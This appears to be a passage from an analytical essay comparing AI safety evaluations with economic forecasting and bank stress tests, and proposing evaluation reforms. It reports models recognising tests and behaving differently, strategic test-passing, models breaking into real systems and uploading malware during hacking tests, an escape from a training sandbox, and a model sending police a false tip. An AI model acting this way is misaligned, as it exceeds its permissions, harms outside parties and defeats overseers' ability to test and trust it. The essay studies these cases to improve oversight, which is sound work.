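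An experiment inside the IARPA tournament is more convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that brief training can improve forecasts. Tetlock's team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either about an hour of training in probability and common biases or no training. The trained group's forecasts were roughly 10 per cent more accurate over the following year.

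## Where does the comparison with AI safety evaluations hold, and where does it fail?

AI developers have begun to score their own forecasts too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predicted how often new OpenAI models would misbehave and compared the predictions with what happened after release. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast.

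The researchers used the simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing sexual content and deceiving the user about which tools it had used. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts beat a simple assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but were no better on average. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts did about as well against a formula that uses only past inflation. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. It came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

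Some of the other likenesses between the two fields are weaker, and several fit bank supervision better than economic forecasting.

| | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | |
| Tests in ordinary conditions miss rare failures | Well, but evaluators can also go looking for failures |
| Behaviour changes with the regime | Well, but evaluators can't predict the direction |
| A measure that becomes a target loses its meaning | Very well |
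| Each part passes while the whole is at risk | Plausible, with little evidence |
| Evaluators depend on those they evaluate | Well for bank supervision, badly for forecasting |
| **Differences** | |
| An AI model can be copied and retested | A large advantage over economics |
| A model may aim to pass the test | Unlike households, but banks do it too |
| An evaluation can stop a release | Real, and it hides false alarms |
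| Models are replaced within months | Matters for rare failures, less for common ones |

### Rare failures

Like the Federal Reserve's error bands, which were based on calm years, AI safety tests provide little information about rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing it. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

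If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Most published AI safety tests aren't designed to find unforeseen risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 were designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already understood, and only two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

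The benchmarks also give little information about how often a failure would occur in use. In one example from Yu and colleagues, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (98 per cent) and hateful requests (95 per cent), but hateful requests were almost three times as common in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of such requests gives about 1 harmful reply per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 for hate. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm.

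Evaluators can create rare conditions on purpose, which economists can't do with events such as banking panics. Suppose a model fails only when one of its tools breaks in the middle of a task. If a tool breaks in one conversation in 1,000, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those conversations, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. An evaluator who simulates a million conversations with broken tools will see about 100 failures, and can divide that failure rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

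Evaluators have to think of broken tools before they can test how a model handles them. Similarly, economists could have studied shadow banks' short-term debt before 2008, but few did. Old conversations with an earlier model are no help with dangers that come from abilities that model didn't have.

### Tests as a separate regime

The Lucas critique has a counterpart in AI testing. A safety test and ordinary use are two regimes, like two economic policies, and the evaluator uses a model's behaviour in the test to predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

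A model's behaviour can change between two settings even when it has the same information in both. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless request hid a danger. In one task, a colleague asks a robot to put whatever needs to be kept cold in the fridge, but the items include a Salmonella culture and the fridge is only for reagents. Alt presented each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Each model did each task ten times in every setting.

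The models chose the dangerous action in 14 per cent of the chat episodes and 47 per cent of those with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 to 80 per cent, so its chat results were almost useless for predicting what it would do as a robot controller. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures.

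This supports half of Lucas's argument. The relationship between the models' chat responses and their actions broke down, but nothing suggests that the models were responding to new rules. Evaluation awareness is a closer parallel, because a model's behaviour may depend on whether it classifies its situation as a test or as deployment.

Models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the user had a real problem to solve. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

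They then calculated how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The weakest models scored 76 per cent and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test.

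Williams and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The researchers' simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, looked much more like ordinary use.

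Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, review several experiments. One found that a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its behaviour. Another found that such awareness made one model refuse more requests, and a third that it reduced covert misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

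Evaluators can't establish whether a model can tell a test from an ordinary conversation just by reading its answers. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of all six models they studied distinguished the two, yet at least 94 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

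The comparison with Lucas holds because, in both fields, a good record in one regime is weak evidence about another. But Lucas could work out which way people would respond to a policy, as with the temporary tax credit, whereas a model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. AI evaluators also have no agreed equivalent of the tastes and technology on which economists rebuilt their models.

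### When a score becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made his best-known argument in a 1975 paper about British monetary policy. Economists had found a steady relationship in 1960s data between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. A central bank could apparently use it to choose the interest rate that would produce the money growth it wanted. But after 1971, when the authorities removed limits on bank lending and relied more on interest rates, the quantity of money grew much faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control.

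Suppose total spending has always been twice the amount in bank deposits, so deposits of 100 go with spending of 200. To hold spending at 200, the government limits deposits to 100. Some customers then keep another 10 in accounts that the official measure leaves out, and spend just as freely from those. Spending rises to 220 while measured deposits stay at 100.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies a popular version of Goodhart's law to AI: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could hardly separate the best models because their scores had become so similar. This is poor evidence for Goodhart's law by itself, because scores also bunch together when all the models are good at the task.

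In a better example, described by Heidari and colleagues, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned being tested. A developer could get the same improvement unintentionally if the training data included many papers about evaluation.

Choosing between versions of a model can also distort a score. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each of which misbehaves 5 per cent of the time, and tests each on 100 prompts. By luck, the version that fails least will typically fail only about twice. The developer releases that version and honestly reports a failure rate of 2 per cent, but its failure rate on a fresh set of prompts would typically be about 5 per cent.

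The comparison depends most on this similarity, and the pressure on the measure is probably stronger in AI because training can push a model directly towards a higher score, whereas the customers in the banking example had to find their own way round the limit. An evaluator can reduce the damage by keeping some tests secret and writing new ones, but a macroeconomist who has used up the historical data has to wait for more.

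### Many systems together

AI evaluators mostly test one model at a time, so they could miss a danger to the system as a whole, as bank risk managers did before 2008.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each system fails on one day in 100. If the systems are unrelated, about one will fail on a typical day, and the other hospitals can help. If all the hospitals use the same model with the same flaw, no system fails for 99 days and then all 100 fail on the same day. Testing a single system gives the same score in both cases.

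There is little evidence on how serious this is, so the comparison is a reasonable warning but not much more. LLMArena, one of the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues credit with finding unforeseen risks, puts several models together and can reveal problems, such as herding, that arise only when models interact. Before 2008, bank supervisors could in principle have added up who owed what to whom. It is less clear what an AI evaluator should add up, though they could start with the number of important services that rely on the same model.

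### Who controls the evidence?

AI developers test their own models and control much of what outsiders need to test them. Macroeconomic forecasters study an economy that has no such control over its own evaluation.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this disadvantage by repeating their forecasts with WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's recent private data. These forecasts missed the true rates by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the forecasts based on OpenAI's data. For kinds of misbehaviour that can depend on a model's private reasoning, they were off by a factor of 2.5 when the automated grader could read that reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, though that difference could be due to chance. An outsider can still learn something useful, but in this case the people who published the comparison worked for the company that made the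 models.

Government evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes three years of testing in partnership with industry and states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Such a body has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even if it never softens a finding.

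Bank supervision is the right comparison here. Like AI evaluators, supervisors need information from the firms they judge, but the Federal Reserve can demand it by law and can restrict a bank's dividends. Some AI evaluations don't need the developer's permission. For example, Alt tested six commercial and public models from outside and published embarrassing results for three of them.

### Copies and reruns

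AI evaluators can rerun the system they are evaluating, which economists cannot do with the economy. The Bank of England's explanation of its 2022 inflation error therefore depended on which model its staff used.

Williams and colleagues did this after their worst error. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They had forecast that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The error could have come from a change in what users asked or from a difference between the test set-up and the real service. To find out which, they tested GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had had with it. This ruled out a change in users' requests, so any remaining error had to come from the set-up. Most of the error remained. With a perfect copy of the real service, their largest error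 in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

Evaluators can even change a model's internal state and repeat the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to add a certain kind of note to its code more often when it was being tested. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress its awareness of the test, it behaved as it did in ordinary use. The result is promising, but the researchers knew what success would look like because they had planted the difference themselves. An evaluator who suspects a difference but doesn't know what it is can't check the result this way.

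Copying a model also makes it easy to overestimate how much one has learned. Alt ran 11,480 episodes, but they covered only eleven tasks, and repeating those tasks reveals little about any other task, so Alt based the main statistical tests on tasks rather than episodes. Similarly, an economist with 50 years of quarterly data has 200 observations but perhaps only seven recessions.

Some tests would be too dangerous to run realistically. For example, an evaluator can't let a model try to spread across the real internet to see whether it can. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception and self-copying. None of the studies scored highly for how well its results would carry over to real use. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able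 to get evidence that does carry over for the most dangerous abilities and tendencies.

### Models that aim to pass

Households respond to a new policy without trying to mislead the people forecasting their spending, but an AI model might try to mislead its evaluators. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Like that software, a model wouldn't need wishes of its own, because it would only have to behave as if it were trying to pass.

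They show how much this matters with an imaginary AI coding assistant. Its developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is malicious and would write code with deliberate security holes. The assistant then passes 1,000 tests. The right conclusion depends on how a malicious assistant would act. The middle row of the table is an added illustration.

| How a malicious assistant would act | Chance it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance it is malicious, given that it passed |
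|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random, 1 time in 100 | 0.004% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| Can't spot tests, so misbehaves only 1 time in 10,000 | 90% | 48% |
| Spots every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 50% |

The same results can be almost conclusive or worthless, and in the last case more tests of the same kind won't help. Caution alone protects the assistant in the middle row nearly as well, but the assistant then causes only about one security hole in 10,000 uses.

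It is uncertain how likely current models are to act this way. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible", mostly because the experiments were artificial. Their rating covers models released up to mid-2025 and describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a more recent paper for the AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

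This differs from macroeconomic forecasting, but the problem is familiar in finance, where Michael Barr expects banks to take advantage of published stress-test models. A bank supervisor who assumes that banks will exploit the test is better prepared for it than an economist who treats every error as a shock.

### Stopping a release

A central bank's forecast is one of several things a committee considers before it sets an interest rate, but a developer may refuse to release a model because of a single evaluation. The closest financial parallel to such an evaluation is the stress test, which can force a bank to hold more capital.

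An evaluation that can stop a model's release is more useful but harder to score. Suppose evaluators test 20 models and call five of them dangerous, and the developer holds those five back. One of the other 15 later causes serious harm. The evaluators know that they missed one, but they can't tell how many of the five were false alarms. The method of Williams and colleagues ends by checking the forecast against real use, which is possible only if the developer releases the model. Economists can usually score a recession forecast, unless the government acted on it and prevented the recession.

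It also gives people a reason to want a mild test, as the bankers at Andrew Haldane's seminar did. Evaluators may feel similar pressure when their test could delay a valuable product, especially if the developer pays for the work.

### Short lives and short records

A developer may replace a model before evaluators understand how it behaves in use. Williams and colleagues studied four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed were already about a generation behind the best models.

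This matters less than it seems to for common kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with real outcomes from only three releases, and the forecasts were closely related to the outcomes. The 60 comparisons amount to fewer than 60 independent tests, because the models were similar and the categories were the same each time. Still, an economist who forecasts growth once a year would need 60 years to collect as many results. The results from Williams and colleagues are evidence about the forecasting method, so they can still apply when a model is replaced, provided the next one isn't too different.

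An evaluation method's flaws can take years to show up if they rarely lead to disaster. Suppose a method wrongly approves one catastrophic model in every 50, and a developer releases six models a year. On average, more than eight years would pass before the first disaster revealed the flaw. Until then, the method would have a perfect record, mostly on models that nobody uses any more.

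## What could AI evaluators put in place before a large failure?

Small failures can reveal some flaws in an evaluation method before a catastrophe does, and AI developers had several such failures in 2026. Parts of their response resemble what economists and bank regulators did after 2008, but developers mostly improvised after each surprise.

### The surprises of 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, a model tries to find secret data on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get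 into a security company's database.

Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied too heavily on the model's stated reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

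Its first search for such incidents had also been incomplete, covering about 141,000 transcripts but missing a set that should have been included. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, the independent evaluation group, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, except that it had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. According to a source in Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the parties to tests with internet access had not fully agreed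 on procedures and safeguards.

In October Anthropic reported milder misbehaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it when Anthropic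 told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

METR found a different kind of error in a published risk report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic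 said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then adopted procedures under which monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. These require staff to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI paused training again after an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and escaped its restricted training environment on 20 September. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

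OpenAI paused its most capable models again until 1 October. It moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But if the August procedure still applies, staff could take up to an hour to give that order.

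| Surprise | Who found it | Who published it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during hacking tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Live blocking of escape attempts, new tests, rules for testing partners |
| Actions outside the exercise in British tests | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute | The institute no longer connects hacking tests to the internet as standard |
| False police tip and similar actions | Anthropic | Anthropic | No live internet access in internal evaluations until monitoring improves |
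| Understated acceleration | METR | METR | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |
| Escape from OpenAI's training environment | OpenAI | OpenAI | Offline training, faster shutdown |

To their credit, developers found and published most of these errors themselves, but this means the public record leaves out any error they missed or chose not to disclose. METR could detect the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates only because Anthropic let it read both.

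### Predictions that can fail

Before each release, a developer could publish the probability it gives to each of several specific events happening by a set date. Outsiders could then score these forecasts. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before looking at the results, but the public saw the forecasts and results together. If forecasts stay private until the results are known, a developer can quietly drop the ones that fail.

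A prediction has to be precise enough to be proved wrong, and "the model will rarely submit forms without permission" is too vague for that. A better version would state that the model will submit unrequested forms in fewer than one task in 100,000 over the first 90 days. It would also name an outside body to check a random sample of a million tasks. The limit corresponds to about ten cases in that sample, so 30 would clearly exceed it.

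The argument over acceleration shows that a dated forecast can be useful but hard to score. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts this with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR said a figure near 1.3 would not have surprised it either. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on the benchmark index METR used had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but a judge could mark it wrong only if the two had agreed on the method in advance.

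False precision is therefore a danger. A developer that gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance has not measured the risk that accurately, and a dozen releases without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence of whether the true figure was 0.1 or 2 per cent. Scoring works for common misbehaviour and near misses, but a published probability of catastrophe is mainly a record of what the developer believed when it decided to release.

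Some predictions would also help attackers, for instance by revealing which safeguard the developer trusts least. A developer could deposit these predictions with an outside body on the day of release and publish them later. The outside body should choose some of the questions, since a developer that chooses them all can pick easy ones.

### Twenty incidents with one cause

A fair score also depends on whether the predicted events are connected. In an invented example, an evaluator lists 20 separate incidents that could follow a release and gives each a 5 per cent chance. On average one of them should happen, but four do. If the incidents are independent, the chance of four or more is

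1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) = 0.016,

where the figures in brackets are the chances of none, one, two and three. An outcome with a probability of 1.6 per cent is good evidence that the evaluator's estimates were too low.

Now suppose all 20 safeguards were checked in the same test environment, which has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, each incident has a 32 per cent chance of happening, and if it is sound, 2 per cent. The overall chance of each incident is still 5 per cent:

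0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.

The evaluator's 20 figures are correct and still add up to one expected incident, but the chance of four or more is now about 9 per cent, nearly six times as high as before. She can't see this difference from the list or its total. Four incidents are now weak evidence that she is a bad forecaster but strong evidence that the environment is faulty, because they raise the chance of a fault from 10 to about 95 per cent. She should inspect the environment before any of the other 16 incidents occur.

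An evaluator therefore needs a separate forecast for the whole, such as the chance of four or more incidents within a year, and a list of what the 20 have in common. The real incidents had much in common. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which Anthropic's four break-ins happened. Axios reported that an OpenAI incident involving Irregular, a company that tests AI models, closely resembled one of Anthropic's.

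### Sorting errors by source

The Bank of England now publishes an account of its forecast errors that divides them by cause. An AI developer could do something similar, although the causes would be different:

| Where the error arose | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Anthropic's rules for Claude Haiku 4.5 did not forbid submitting forms |
| Test environment | Hacking tests had an internet connection that they were not meant to have |
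| Coverage of the tests | Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution |
| Model | Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real |
| Monitor | The model's reasoning persuaded an automated monitor that the targets were simulated |
| Published summary | "Not yet by a factor of 2" left out the company's own doubts |

When Anthropic later ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one.

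One incident can belong in several rows, and a developer may be tempted to stop at the most comfortable explanation. Anthropic's July account attributed the break-ins mostly to the environment, which an engineer can fix quickly, and its September account added the model as a cause. The Bank of England's staff faced the same temptation with their inflation error. Requiring a review of each explanation after, say, two months would help, particularly if the reviewer had no part in the original explanation.

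Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months and has promised to report more often on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it includes. Other developers would have to use the same categories, and state how thoroughly they searched for incidents, before anyone could compare their reports. If one company searches 481 million transcripts and another searches 10,000, the more thorough company will probably report more incidents and look worse.

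Secrecy is sometimes justified. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations involved in the October cases, partly because their systems still had weaknesses. Detailed accounts of a test can also spoil it if later models train on them. Publishing a summary and sharing the full version only with other evaluators would avoid some of these problems.

### A shared severe scenario

Several people have proposed stress tests for AI, modelled on those for banks. An AI version might run as follows:

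1. A body independent of the developers writes a scenario and keeps the details secret until the test.
2. Each developer's strongest model faces it under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts.
3. The body publishes the results in a common form.
4. A result beyond a set limit has a consequence that everyone agreed to beforehand, such as a delay or tighter monitoring.

Anthropic has built a test that could serve for the first two steps. It recreated the faulty hacking test, with no permitted solution, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models in about 30 per cent. If OpenAI's and Google's models took the same test, readers could judge whether 30 per cent was unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to a common exercise so far, but it was only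 a pilot. It assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The analogy with bank stress tests is weakest at the pass mark. A bank that fails its test can add a known amount of capital, and a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whatever caused it. Nobody knows how much extra monitoring would make up for a 30 per cent failure rate, or whether that monitoring would work against a different failure. Anthropic also warned that its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in real use.

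In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Kathryn Judge argues that public money was essential to the success of the American bank stress test of 2009. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion that it could use for banks in trouble. Judge argues that regulators avoid public tests that might produce bad news unless they can contain the consequences. An AI supervisor would also be tempted to avoid such tests if thousands of businesses relied on a model that might fail. It would need an alternative to switching the model off, such as an older version that customers could return to at short notice.

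Publishing too much about the test is also risky. Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies behind much of America's mortgage market, ran a stress test with a published formula that it failed to keep up to date. Both companies passed, and the government then had to put about $190 billion into them. A published AI scenario would become outdated much faster, because developers can train the next model on it.

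### Who would own the shared risks?

Each developer can examine its own models, but nobody is clearly responsible for risks that are visible only across companies. A flaw in a testing partner's environment could affect every one of its clients. Several developers might also use the same monitoring method or open software and discover its weakness at the same time.

A body responsible for these risks could start by keeping a register of what developers share, including testing firms, software, data centres and monitoring methods. It could also collect near-miss reports from every developer and warn the others when two looked alike. Axios reported the similarity between the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents within a week of Anthropic's disclosure, but the fourth Anthropic incident had happened in January. An earlier warning might have prompted other companies to check their connections before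 the summer.

The records of Britain's Standing Committee before 2008 and America's council of regulators since then suggest that giving the task to a committee may achieve little. An AI body would need at least the right to demand information. At present, the AI Security Institute and METR depend largely on what companies agree to give them.

It would also need more people. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic covered one question at one company, and it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take more than eight people working all year.

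The best argument against a single owner is that its mistakes would affect everyone. If it approved one monitoring method and the whole industry adopted it, it would create the kind of shared cause of failure it was meant to find. Developers would also worry about rivals learning their secrets, and staff who hoped for jobs at the companies might scrutinize them less. A register of shared dependencies seems the better starting point because it is less likely to spread mistakes than a power to approve methods.

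### An inquiry agreed in advance

After the break-ins, Anthropic and METR signed an agreement for an independent investigation. It gives METR eight weeks of access to transcripts and employees, which can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic has said it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. METR also briefly investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR had far more access and could disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence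 that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the details was that they could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and some people worried about AI might even welcome the secrecy. But readers have to take METR's word for a conclusion that affects public policy. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A less confrontational solution would be to let a few government officials or independent experts read everything under a duty of confidentiality and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

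A standing agreement, made before anyone has an incident to hide, could define which events trigger an inquiry, how soon investigators get the records, what the company may redact and who may read the redacted parts. American air accident investigations work partly because litigants can't use the investigators' reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to talk. An AI developer could use similar protection to avoid responsibility, but in aviation, courts can still use the underlying facts.

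Fixed triggers might also miss the most informative cases. Few people would have listed "sends an invented tip through a web form" as a trigger in an agreement, so the investigators should also be able to open a few inquiries a year on their own judgement.

Companies can capture their evaluators even without paying them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and depends on the company for future access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, yet METR got wider access in August. That is encouraging, but a right of access would be much better than relying on one company's tolerance of criticism.

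### Existing duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law, as signed, counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so it probably would not have required a report on the false police tip or the malicious software.

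Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model riskier than any they have now. This estimate is close to a dated prediction, but the code does not require anyone to check it against what happens.

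OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but to models used internally only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. The model that escaped in September was internal, so it matters which cases the framework covers.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). They made this further commitment under the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know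 what they have to check.

The companies will also choose their own auditors. Before 2008, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that was too strict could lose the business to a competitor. The six companies could avoid this by paying auditors through a common fund and letting a public body assign each company a new auditor every few years.
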